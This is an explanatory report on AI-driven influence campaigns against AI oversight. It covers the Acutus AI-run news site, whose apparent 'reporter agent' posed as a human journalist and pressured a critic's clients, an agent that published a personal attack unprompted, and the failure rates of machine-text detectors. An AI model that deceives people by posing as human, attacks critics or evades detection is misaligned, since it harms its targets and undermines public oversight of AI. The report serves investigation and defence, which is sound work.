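# Detecting AI-driven influence campaigns against AI regulators, critics and safety researchers

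## What counts as an influence campaign against AI oversight?

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shift opinion or behaviour that hides who is behind it or what they want. Governments, companies and political groups ran such operations long before the internet, and social media gave them a cheap way to reach people while posing as someone else. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have cut the cost further. A model can write the articles and comments, and an AI agent (a language model connected to tools that let it browse, post, email and run code over many steps) can also open the accounts and do the posting. AI oversight is the work of the people who regulate, criticise or study AI, and a campaign against it would use these methods to discredit, mislead or wear down those people.

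Companies that investigate influence operations define them slightly differently. Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, Nathaniel Gleicher (2019), in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, called them coordinated campaigns that seek to manipulate public debate. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) requires that the people responsible hide their identity or intentions. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence is enough, and concealment is typical but not required. A lobby group that publishes falsehoods under its own name, for an obvious purpose, might therefore meet Anthropic's definition but would not meet OpenAI's. OpenAI's narrower definition works better for AI policy because people disagree honestly and bitterly about how dangerous AI is, and a test based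 on concealment means investigators don't have to decide who is right.

### Neighbouring terms, and what falls outside them

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts working together while misrepresenting who runs them. Many of these accounts are sock puppets, which have invented identities and an owner who hides the connection. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, the policy for Facebook and Instagram, reserves the term for sophisticated networks in which false identities are central and the operators work to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that the network mainly seek to manipulate public debate. The policy also forbids using fake accounts to abuse Meta's reporting tools to harass or silence people. An attacker could abuse these tools to try to get a critic's account suspended without publishing anything about her.

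Astroturfing makes a sponsored message look like the spontaneous view of ordinary people. *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the US senator Lloyd Bentsen, who alluded to AstroTurf, a brand of synthetic grass, after receiving a pile of letters against his plan to raise alcohol taxes in 1985. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) defines political astroturfing by its central coordination and its use of participants who pretend to be citizens acting independently.

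Targeted harassment is repeated hostile attention to a named person, meant to frighten, exhaust or discredit them. It becomes an influence operation when somebody organises it and hides that they did so. Harassment that is entirely open may be vile, but it isn't an influence operation.

Open lobbying and disclosed advertising do not count as influence campaigns here. The marketing trade site PPC Land treats advocacy under the sponsor's own name as ordinary lobbying or advertising, and calls it astroturfing when the sponsor hides its involvement. Most investigators would draw the same line. An AI company that sends its lobbyists to argue against a safety bill is not astroturfing, and neither is a campaign group that buys advertisements under its own name calling the company reckless.

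Sincere anger is harder to separate from a campaign because it can look organised. Thousands of people may post much the same thing within an hour of bad news. A charity may give its members a template letter, and a legislator then gets identical letters from five hundred real voters. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) distinguishes intentional coordination from collective behaviour that emerges spontaneously. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) concede that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts that are hard to tell from malicious ones. They also warn that people can discredit real users by falsely accusing them of being bots.

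An influence operation can campaign on the same issue as a sincere movement. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, likely run from China, that produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for rising electricity bills. The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese and posed as Americans from a variety of backgrounds, according to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026). OpenAI describes the worry about energy prices as an existing public concern, and found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity. The operation is therefore no reason to suspect Americans who object to a data centre near them. OpenAI also depends on data centres and has a commercial interest in how the public sees their opponents, which is a reason to check its evidence about the accounts but not to dismiss it.

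### The targets

A campaign against AI oversight would target regulators, legislators and their staff, campaigners, journalists who cover the industry, and safety researchers, some of whom work for AI companies.

Investigators usually grade an operation by how far its content spreads. The Breakout Scale, which both OpenAI and Anthropic use, has six categories, starting with content that stays inside one community on one platform. Most operations score low, and Anthropic reports that most of the content it uncovered drew little or no authentic engagement. In research that Schroeder and colleagues cite, the 2016 Russian campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) also treats whether AI-assisted campaigns change public opinion as an open question, even though AI raises their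 quantity and quality.

All of that concerns mass audiences, but AI oversight doesn't depend on them in the same way. The fate of a bill can depend on a few committee members and the aides who brief them. Few reporters cover the subject closely, and they call the same experts. An AI-run news site that attacks AI critics, as Acutus did, only needs to appear in the results when one of those reporters or aides searches for a critic's name. Such a campaign could succeed in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, with almost nobody outside the field noticing. This is an inference from the small size of the community, not a measured effect, but it means a low reach score is weak evidence that a campaign is harmless.

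Schroeder and colleagues warn that thousands of AI personas could abuse an academic, journalist or politician while adapting to the target's replies. The target might withdraw from public life before any monitoring team had worked out that the critics were fake. This is a projection, and the nearest documented cases come from other fields. Anthropic found operators who cloned a real activist's account and used it to talk with his contacts inside Iran. It also found operators who compiled counter-dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs, and a Turkish technology firm whose platform produced fabricated intelligence dossiers about a Malaysian opposition politician and civil-society organisations. Each of these methods would be easy to use against an AI regulator or a safety researcher.

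### Who might be behind a campaign, and how much the AI does

There are four possible origins. One is a state. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) concerns accounts whose prompts used the vocabulary of China's public security system, and one user described the accounts it ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. Even so, OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for. (The related accounts attacked OpenAI itself, and the data-centre accounts attacked AI infrastructure, so neither was a campaign against people who oversee AI.)

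Influence campaigns may also originate with industry or political groups, which often work through contractors. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites with differing political lines to a French advertising agency, LKM Company. Anthropic found hints of customers with a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda but could not confirm who commissioned the work.

One person can now run an operation that once took a team. Anthropic's investigators have watched lone hackers attack many victims at once, and they say an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible. The same is probably true of propaganda, which takes less technical skill.

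Finally, an AI system may act without instruction. The most cited case is MJ Rathbun, an AI agent that published a personal attack on a software developer. Simulations also show that agents can coordinate without detailed orders. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), researchers supplied the goals, but agents told only which others shared their goals coordinated almost as well as agents that deliberated and voted on a plan.

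How much the AI does in a campaign is a separate question from who is behind it, and there are four degrees. At the lowest, people use the model as a writing aid. The Russian operators whom OpenAI banned in August 2026 used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. OpenAI sampled 36 of the institute's own articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name, so a detector for machine-written text run on the institute's website would probably have missed the deception.

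LKM Company's software automatically sent Claude standard prompts with fixed output formats and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists.

When an agent works under supervision, people choose the aim and the AI carries out most of the steps. US officials and security researchers described such campaigns to The New York Times, in a story republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). Groups in Iran, China and Israel used hundreds of agents to open fake accounts and fill them with false posts. The groups used Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer monitoring them, and in most cases had switched off the safeguards. The results were crude, but the officials, who spoke anonymously, called it one of the first times that agents had handled every stage of a campaign.

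In the last degree, an agent carries out an attack that no person specifically asked for. Schroeder and colleagues use "swarm" for a set of agents that have persistent identities and memory, pursue shared objectives while varying their wording, adapt to reactions in real time, can work across platforms and need little human oversight. A swarm could fall under either of the two higher degrees, depending on who picked the target.

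A more autonomous AI system does not necessarily do more damage. Anthropic makes this point about hacking, where people directed every step of several of the worst intrusions it found. Similarly, one person with a grudge and a chatbot can hurt a researcher more than a large group of error-prone AI agents can.

### Actors, behaviour and content

The usual framework for analysing an influence operation comes from *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, a 2019 working paper by Camille François, then at the network-analysis firm Graphika. Manipulative actors are the people who knowingly run a covert campaign. Deceptive behaviour covers the techniques, from bot armies to paid commenters, that let a few people appear to have the impact of many. Harmful content is the material the campaign spreads. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* later added distribution, and Pamment's *Crafting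 an EU Disinformation Framework* added degree and effect.

One of François's examples shows that the content, behaviour and actor in a campaign can be identified years apart. In September 2014 a set of Twitter accounts spread news of a toxic chemical leak in Louisiana. Officials soon recognised the content as a hoax. Later it became clear that the accounts were coordinated to create the impression of a local panic. Platforms and the US government took several more years to confirm that the actor was the Internet Research Agency in Saint Petersburg.

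The actor part of the framework also depends on knowledge and intent, so someone can help an operation without being a manipulative actor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports on a fake Latin American think tank that relied on people who did not know they were helping a Russian operation.

François observed that governments concentrated on content while technology companies converged on behaviour. Content attracts regulators because everyone can see it, but lawmakers struggle to define harmful content, and human rights law protects much of the speech they would like to remove. Rules about behaviour avoid these problems. When Facebook took down 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it did so because the people running them had coordinated and used fake accounts to misrepresent themselves, not because of what they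 had posted. Applied consistently, this approach protects both sides of the AI debate. Real people hold the opinions "this bill will kill start-ups" and "this company is gambling with our lives", so neither statement is evidence of a campaign until someone looks at who is posting it and how.

A further, technical reason is that operators can now reword a message endlessly with almost no effort, while habits are harder to disguise. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) compared behaviour and text as ways to identify trolls among 12,064 Reddit users from 2015 to 2018, 99 of whom Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency. One set of classifiers used only what each user did next in a given situation, such as starting a thread, replying or waiting. Another used the text. Performance was measured by macro-F1, which reflects both missed accounts and wrongly flagged ones, averaged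 over trolls and ordinary users. On full histories, the best behavioural classifier scored 94.9% and the text classifier 91.2%. With only three actions, the scores were 91.4% and 74.2%. The Russian accounts tended to begin by starting several threads in quick succession, whereas most newcomers reply to other people.

But people ran those Russian accounts, before modern language models existed. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI personas to vary their posting rhythms to defeat this sort of test. As François noted in 2019, relying on behaviour also puts anyone outside the platforms at a disadvantage, because the companies can see far more of it than researchers, journalists or the targets can.

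### Four questions that need different evidence

"Was this an AI influence campaign?" is really four questions, and the people who can answer one of them often cannot answer the next.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the text machine-written? | The wording; the model provider's records | Anyone with the text; the provider |
| Are the accounts coordinated? | Timing, creation dates, shared links, common servers | The platform; outside researchers, in part |
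| Who is the sponsor? | Payments, contracts, registrations, insiders | Banks, contractors, courts |
| Did the AI act on its own? | The agent's instructions and its activity logs | The operator; sometimes the provider |

In its "Tech and Tariffs" investigation, OpenAI judged a group of X accounts to be coordinated, although it found no sign that any of them had posted text from its models. The accounts claimed, falsely according to OpenAI, that their owners' ChatGPT data had been compromised. OpenAI based its judgment on two patterns: the accounts repeatedly amplified accounts from the Chinese operation, and accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other. All the accounts quoting that post dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. The exact sponsor remained unknown.

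An invented case shows how to apply all four questions. A state senator proposes independent safety audits for large AI models, and a university researcher, Dr Okafor, testifies in favour. Within a week, the senator's office receives three hundred emails opposing the bill. Forty accounts on X accuse Dr Okafor of taking money from a foreign government and link to an article on an obscure news site.

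Suppose a reliable test shows that a language model wrote most of the emails. The senator's staff call some of the senders and find that they are small-business owners who dislike the bill and had asked a chatbot to tidy up their letters, so the opinions are the voters' own. The forty accounts, by contrast, were all created in the same two weeks and repost one another in the same order every morning. Somebody is coordinating them, but it could be a foreign ministry, a trade association or one man with a grudge and access to a free model, and whoever it is could have typed every post by hand.

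Then a lawsuit turns up invoices showing that a trade association paid a marketing firm to run the accounts. The invoices identify the sponsor but not who came up with the accusation. The contract was for "visible opposition to the bill", and the firm gave an agent that goal and forty sets of login details. Only the agent's instructions and logs can show whether an employee told it to target Dr Okafor or it chose her itself. If investigators had found those logs first and learned that nobody had told the agent to attack her, they would still not have known who was paying for the accounts.

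## How was an AI-run news site that attacked AI critics found out?

The Wire by Acutus went online on 29 December 2025 as a news service whose "independent reporting" any publisher could reprint for free. In under four months it published 94 articles, with no bylines or named editor, on subjects from pharmacy reform to Senate races. About 15% were about AI. These criticised states that regulate AI, disparaged Anthropic, and blamed the rhetoric of journalists and grassroots organisers for recent violence against OpenAI.

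In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, published by Model Republic on 24 April 2026, Tyler Johnston showed that software had written most of the site and argued that a political group funded by OpenAI's president was probably behind it. Johnston isn't neutral, since he leads The Midas Project, a nonprofit that runs Model Republic and criticizes OpenAI, and he says the same political network had already attacked him through an anonymous X account. But much of his evidence was on a public website, where anyone could check it.

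### The emails from "Michael Chen"

In February 2026 a reporter calling himself Michael Chen emailed PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, to ask for a response to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* credits Model Republic with discovering that Chen did not exist, so PauseAI seems to have taken the email for an ordinary, if hostile, press request for two months. Acutus later condemned PauseAI after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

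In April Chen wrote to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, this time about an AI bill in Tennessee. The email gave the full title of an article that Chen had supposedly not yet reported, and its framing was loaded. Chen offered a written Q&A but no phone call. He wrote from a generic address beginning with "reporter", which is odd for a publication that claims many contributors. Calvin forwarded a screenshot to Johnston, who searched the web and social media and found nobody called Michael Chen with a public connection to Acutus.

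Each of these signs has an innocent explanation. Busy reporters send written questions, partisan outlets ask loaded ones, and a new freelancer may have no public profile. Together, the signs were a good reason to look further, but they didn't prove who had written the questions.

Johnston also ran the email through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates from the wording whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram classified the email as entirely machine-written. Many real reporters now ask a chatbot to draft their emails, so this result was less informative than the email's other features.

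### The evidence in the site's code

Johnston next ran all 94 articles through Pangram, which classified 69% as fully AI-written, 28% as partly AI-written, and the remaining three articles as human-written. Johnston finds the company's claim of a near-zero false positive rate credible, but an honest outlet that relied on a chatbot could get the same result.

The site's code was more revealing. Acutus was a React app, a type of website that sends each visitor's browser a JavaScript file for building the pages. Its developers had left the staff's private editing screens in that file, so anyone could read the labels on the forms. The form for setting up a new topic had a box called "AI Background Context" for information the AI would use to write its questions and the story. Another box held suggested questions for an "AI interviewer". A large button was labeled "Generate Story Draft", and a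 second, "Regenerate", repeated the process. Other tools extracted quotes from research notes, checked grammar and ran an editorial review.

Johnston says his account of how these parts fitted together is a best guess. Code like this shows what staff could do with the software, but not how often they did it.

His evidence came from the site's story database. The homepage loaded its articles from an address that any browser could open, and the response included the internal record of how each article was made. An automated reviewer had checked every story for things such as accurate quotes, verified sources and Associated Press style. The record listed the reviewer's objections, its proposed corrections and when somebody resolved each one. Some entries also kept a passage labelled "aiOriginalText" next to a suggested edit. That label is hard to explain unless a model wrote the original draft.

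Johnston used the timestamps to calculate how long the staff had spent on these objections. In the median story, the staff resolved the last objection 44 seconds after the first and published the story 10 seconds later. The reviewer gave 42 of the 94 stories an overall status of "needs_revision", but Acutus published all 42.

The 44-second figure is weaker evidence of careless editing than it looks, because it measures only how long somebody took to click through the list of objections. *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* gives it as the time for the entire review, but an editor could have spent half an hour reading the draft before the first click. The 42 stories marked as unrevised are better evidence of carelessness, although their status might not have updated after a correction.

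The code also contained evidence about who Michael Chen was. It referred to a "reporter agent" and included a placeholder message that interviews submitted by "the agent" would appear on the page for review. Real people answered such interview requests. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with Acutus, which he described as the work of independent journalists. His interview appeared in an article on skills-based hiring, eight days before a bill on that subject went to the floor of the House of Representatives.

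Johnston concludes that Chen was an AI agent. The code, the machine-written email and the refusal to talk by phone make that a reasonable inference, but nobody has produced a log of an agent sending the messages, and an employee could have pasted the text into an ordinary mail program. In either case, Chen was a sock puppet and people were involved. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes the production system as fully automated, but somebody had to choose the topics and press the buttons. The evidence supports, at most, an agent working under supervision.

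Acutus's treatment of John Sherman shows how such a system could hurt a critic. Sherman, a longtime broadcast journalist who now campaigns on AI safety, had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. He also runs an unrelated video production and consulting firm. Acutus named each of the firm's clients and reported that it had asked them all whether they knew of his remarks and planned to keep working with him. According to the article, none agreed to comment, though one "privately indicated" that it no longer worked with him.

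A reporter could fairly report on Sherman's words. But writing to his clients put his income at risk, and would have done so even if nobody read the article. Almost nobody read Acutus, and Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it.

The operators may have wanted AI models to read the site. They gave AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, broad permission to copy it. They also added a file for language models that described Acutus as "independent journalism" with a "zero-hallucination editorial standard". A chatbot that relied on this description might repeat an Acutus story to someone who asked about one of the site's targets. Johnston has no example of that happening.

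### From a public relations firm to a super PAC

None of this identified an owner. To find one, Johnston started with the four posts on X. Patrick Hynes, the president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm in New Hampshire, had written one of them and retweeted another.

Other details pointed to Hynes. A surprising share of the articles dealt with New Hampshire and Maine. One quoted Hynes, speaking for Novus, praising the New Hampshire governor's housing policy in terms that suited a home builders' association that was a Novus client. Another attacked pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers, ten days before President Trump signed a law to reform them. The drug makers' trade group PhRMA, also a Novus client, had lobbied for that law. The article quoted nobody from PhRMA, but its internal source log included an entry for "PhRMA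 statements".

Johnston thought more than a third of the articles resembled paid advocacy for interest groups, such as drug companies, cryptocurrency firms, cinema owners and Republican Senate candidates. He saw no editorial reason for one outlet to promote all of these and suggested that they might be clients of a PR firm.

The circumstantial case is good but has weaknesses. A Republican consultant in New Hampshire might share an article about a New Hampshire Senate race regardless of which site published it. "PhRMA statements" could mean press releases that the software had collected from the web. The match between topics and clients would be more convincing if Johnston had compared the articles with the client lists of other Republican firms, since any outlet that publishes articles against regulation will please home builders and drug companies. A connection to Hynes is still much more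 likely than coincidence, because so few people knew the site existed.

Public sources show that Novus listed Targeted Victory, a large Republican consulting firm, as a client, and that Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future.

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Fortune (2025) reported the network's launch in August 2025, with $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians of both parties. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs advocacy campaigns.

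The founding money came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, also gave. The network has received more than $140 million in total, according to a Wikipedia text reprinted in The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*. Brockman and his wife promised $50 million, but the New York Times reported that they had given half and had no plans to give more, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. By October, the network had reported no new donations for the previous quarter, Hashim and Irwin (2026) found in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, and a spokesman said that Conway regretted contributing.

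Leading the Future campaigns mostly in the open. By Hashim and Irwin's count, it spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and who lost a congressional primary in June. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November. Voters could look up who was paying for these campaigns, and they can do the same for Leading the Future's rival, Public First, which favours tighter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went on elections.

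Public records show much less about where the money goes afterwards. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's reporting. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules. The finding shows why an outsider can't simply look up whether Leading the Future paid for Acutus, although it doesn't concern Acutus itself.

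Johnston's remaining evidence for a link was that Acutus made the same arguments about AI as people in Leading the Future's circle. This is weak evidence, because many people hold those views without being paid. He hedged accordingly in the text, writing "If I'm right" and "may be using", but his headline made the stronger claim that "OpenAI's super PAC" appeared to be funding the site.

### The replies

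Leading the Future said in a statement on X, quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, that it had not known about Acutus until the article appeared. It said a third-party vendor had apparently used the platform "without our knowledge" and that it had stopped working with the vendor.

This reply is the best evidence that Acutus had any connection with Leading the Future. Johnston had found a chain of business relationships, any of which might have had nothing to do with the site. Leading the Future had good reason to deny any connection, but it conceded that one of its vendors had used the platform. It did not name the vendor or explain what the vendor had used Acutus for.

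Outsiders can't check whether the group really knew nothing. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) points out that layers of consultants and PR firms let funders claim ignorance, and that such a claim may be damage control or true. A contractor told to produce favourable coverage could well have chosen this method without asking anyone.

OpenAI did not answer Landymore's questions before his article appeared. Its later statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026), says that the company has never donated to a super PAC and that Brockman supports Leading the Future in a personal capacity. It says OpenAI "does not direct the activities" of the group or have any insight into its operations. It also says that groups campaigning on AI should be honest about whom they represent and should not use astroturfing.

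Critics find this separation too convenient. Obsolete collects their reasons:

- Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, helped to set up Leading the Future. He says that he has no part in its daily operations and has given it no feedback since the launch.
- Brockman told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission.
- The head of Build American AI referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a journalist, which OpenAI disputes.
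- Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, says that congressional offices routinely treat Leading the Future's wishes as OpenAI's.

These are good reasons to think that OpenAI's leaders had influence over the super PAC, at least at the start, but they are not evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about a news site used by one of the super PAC's vendors. OpenAI's staff were also divided over the super PAC. Yildirim cites a report that several employees had given more than $200,000 to a group formed to oppose it. If a vendor for Public First had used a site like Acutus, the same reasoning would lead to Amodei and Anthropic, and the last step, from influence to knowledge of the site, would be just as weak.

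The table grades each link as documented if a public record or an admission by someone involved establishes it, inferred if several separate facts point to it, and conjectural if it only fits the known facts.

| Link | Grade | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Software drafted Acutus articles | Documented | Which model it used |
| Novus ran Acutus | Inferred | A contract, or the bills for hosting the site |
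| Targeted Victory was a client of Novus | Documented | What Novus did for it |
| Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future | Documented | Nothing |
| A Leading the Future vendor used Acutus | Documented, by its own statement | The vendor's name, and which articles it wanted |
| That vendor was Novus or Targeted Victory | Conjectural | Invoices |
| Leading the Future ordered the attacks or knew of them | Conjectural, and denied | Messages between the group and the vendor |
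| OpenAI paid for or directed the site | Conjectural, and denied | Any payment or instruction |

Some retellings lost these distinctions, though Landymore kept them and called the links to OpenAI circumstantial and "not a smoking gun". PauseAI, which had been a target, wrote that ownership appeared to trace back to OpenAI and that AI companies now seemed to be using their own models to smear their critics. Johnston had said only that the articles were "perhaps" the work of OpenAI's models, and nothing in the code he described identifies the model.

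### How much the discovery owed to carelessness

The operators could easily have avoided almost every mistake that exposed them. Web developers routinely keep staff screens out of the code they send to the public, and a database can return finished stories without their production history. In a few minutes, the operators could have given Michael Chen a photograph, a LinkedIn page and an email address of his own. Hynes could have refrained from engaging with the articles on X and from appearing in one.

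Without those mistakes, Johnston would have had only a slightly odd email and a set of detector results. He could have said that an anonymous outlet with a political slant relied heavily on AI, but he would not have known about the "reporter agent" or had a record of the 42 unrevised stories. He probably could not have linked the outlet to Novus, and Leading the Future might never have had to reply.

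The discovery also took some luck, because it depended on who received the email. The same invented reporter had contacted PauseAI two months earlier, and the site kept running. Calvin happened to be suspicious, and he knew someone who investigates AI companies and could read a website's code.

In August, Plagiarism Today found that Acutus was still online but had published nothing new since it was exposed. It judged the site a failure on every measure, but noted that it had run for months without anyone noticing. The article also reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, was tracking more than 3,700 AI spam news sites, up from 277 in June 2023. Most probably exist to earn advertising money, and nobody is likely to read every site's source code to find the few that have a political client.

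The emails were the one risk the operators could not remove with better software. To get fresh quotes or pressure a critic's clients, Acutus had to email strangers, any of whom might check who was asking. A more cautious operator could skip the interviews and copy quotes from elsewhere on the web, as Acutus already did for many articles.

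## Can machine-written text be recognised?

Johnston could read Acutus's code and production records, but most people who receive a suspicious email or find a hostile article have only the text. A detector can measure how predictable the text is to a language model, compare it with patterns learned from labelled examples, or look for a hidden signal that the model's maker added. The best commercial detectors now almost never flag a long English text that a person wrote alone as machine-written. They are much less reliable on text written jointly by people and models and on the output of some new models, and most detectors perform poorly on short posts.

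### Tests of predictability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones. The same model can also score existing text by calculating how probable each token was given the ones before it. Early detectors averaged these scores over a passage and classified it as machine-written if the average was high enough. But people also write predictable prose, especially in official letters and press releases.

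*DetectGPT* (2023) introduced a better test, which compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) breaks the procedure into three steps:

1. Perturb. A second model makes many copies of the passage, changing a few words in each.
2. Score. The model suspected of writing the passage calculates the log probability of the original and of every copy. These are negative numbers, and a number closer to zero means a more probable text.
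3. Compare. The detector subtracts the copies' average score from the original's.

The detector computes d(x) = log p(x) − mean log p(x̃), where x is the original text, x̃ is an altered copy and p is the probability under the suspected model. A model tends to choose words it rates as probable, so most changes to its own text make it less probable, and d is clearly positive. Changes to a person's text make little difference on average, so d is near zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine-written paragraph has a log probability of −120 and its copies average −135, while a human paragraph has a log probability of −160 and its copies average −161. The differences are 15 and 1, so the detector flags the first paragraph.

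Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On machine-written news articles, DetectGPT's AUROC was more than 0.1 higher than that of the best earlier test of its type for several models. But it was slow because it had to score many altered copies of each text. Fast-DetectGPT removed the need for these copies by comparing each token with the alternatives the model could have chosen at that point.

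These tests are now mostly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language models rewrite scientific abstracts and ran four free detectors on the results, including Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, a later predictability test that uses two models. With the detectors set to flag 1% of human-written abstracts, each missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites.

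### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns the difference between human and machine text from examples. Nakajima and Mizuno also built classifiers, using a typical procedure. They took 4,000 abstracts that the US journal PNAS had published before ChatGPT existed, paired them with the rewrites, and trained a small language model to tell the two apart. Such a classifier scores each new text and flags it as machine-written if the score is above a chosen threshold. Nakajima and Mizuno set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of about 31,000 other human abstracts.

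A classifier trained on text from the model being tested caught 99.9% of the rewrites in the median case. When trained only on text from the same company's earlier models, it caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new models. But it caught only 26.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta that was the newest in the study. The vocabularies of these two models differed most from those of their predecessors.

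A single classifier trained on text from all 23 models still missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 specialised classifiers side by side caught nearly all the machine text but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts, because each classifier added its own false alarms.

How easily an influence operation's text can be recognised therefore depends a lot on which model the operator uses. The groups in Iran, China and Israel that ran hundreds of agents used Chinese open-weight models, whose text is not necessarily hard to detect. A classifier that Nakajima and Mizuno trained only on Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still caught 86% of the rewrites by the much later Qwen3.8.

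Pangram, the commercial classifier Johnston used on Acutus, splits a text into segments, estimates the probability that each is machine-written, and combines these estimates into a label for the whole text (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*). Its developers also look for human texts that resemble machine writing and train the classifier on them to push its false positive rate towards zero.

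Independent tests suggest that this has worked. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested Pangram on 495 passages of about 500 words, written by established authors and published before 2022. Pangram flagged none of them, although a sample of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of about 0.6%. It also caught all 297 passages that three leading models had written from a short prompt. Of two rival products, GPTZero did almost as well, while Originality.ai wrongly flagged 4% of the human passages. In a larger test of false positives by Nakajima and Mizuno, Pangram flagged one human abstract in 5,000.

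Pangram missed machine-written text far more often than it wrongly flagged human text. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, it labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's as fully human. Pangram retired the tested version on 30 September 2026, and its replacement may do better. But the result shows that a "human" verdict is weak evidence when nobody knows which model an operator might have used.

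### Error rates by length, language and editing

Three other studies cover the kinds of text that are hardest to classify. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages and machine-written counterparts, some shorter than 50 words. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used machine-written text in several languages, along with web pages from before 2022, when almost nobody published such text. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) used text that 99 people wrote in an editor that recorded every change they or a language model made, so the source of each word was known.

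| Text | Detector | Human text flagged | Machine text missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 words, short prompt | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | Epoch AI |
| About 500 words, imitating an author | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 10% | Epoch AI |
| Rewritten scientific abstracts | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8%, by model | Nakajima and Mizuno |
| Under 50 words | Pangram, 2025 | 0% to 2.5%, by genre | 0% to 22%, by genre and model | Jabarian and Imas |
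| Under 50 words | GPTZero, 2025 | 0% to 3.3%, by genre | 0% to 44%, by genre and model | Jabarian and Imas |
| Eight languages other than English | Pangram 4 | At most 2 of 4,724 web pages | 29% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Written by people alone, or less than half by a model | Pangram | 15.5% | Not applicable | Dycke and colleagues |

The results for very short texts probably overstate how well detection works. Jabarian and Imas knew which texts were machine-written and chose the threshold that worked best for each genre, which an investigator can't do. At a fixed threshold, Pangram still did well on the passages overall. The worst figures, 22% and 44%, come from news snippets, of which there seem to have been only nine per model.

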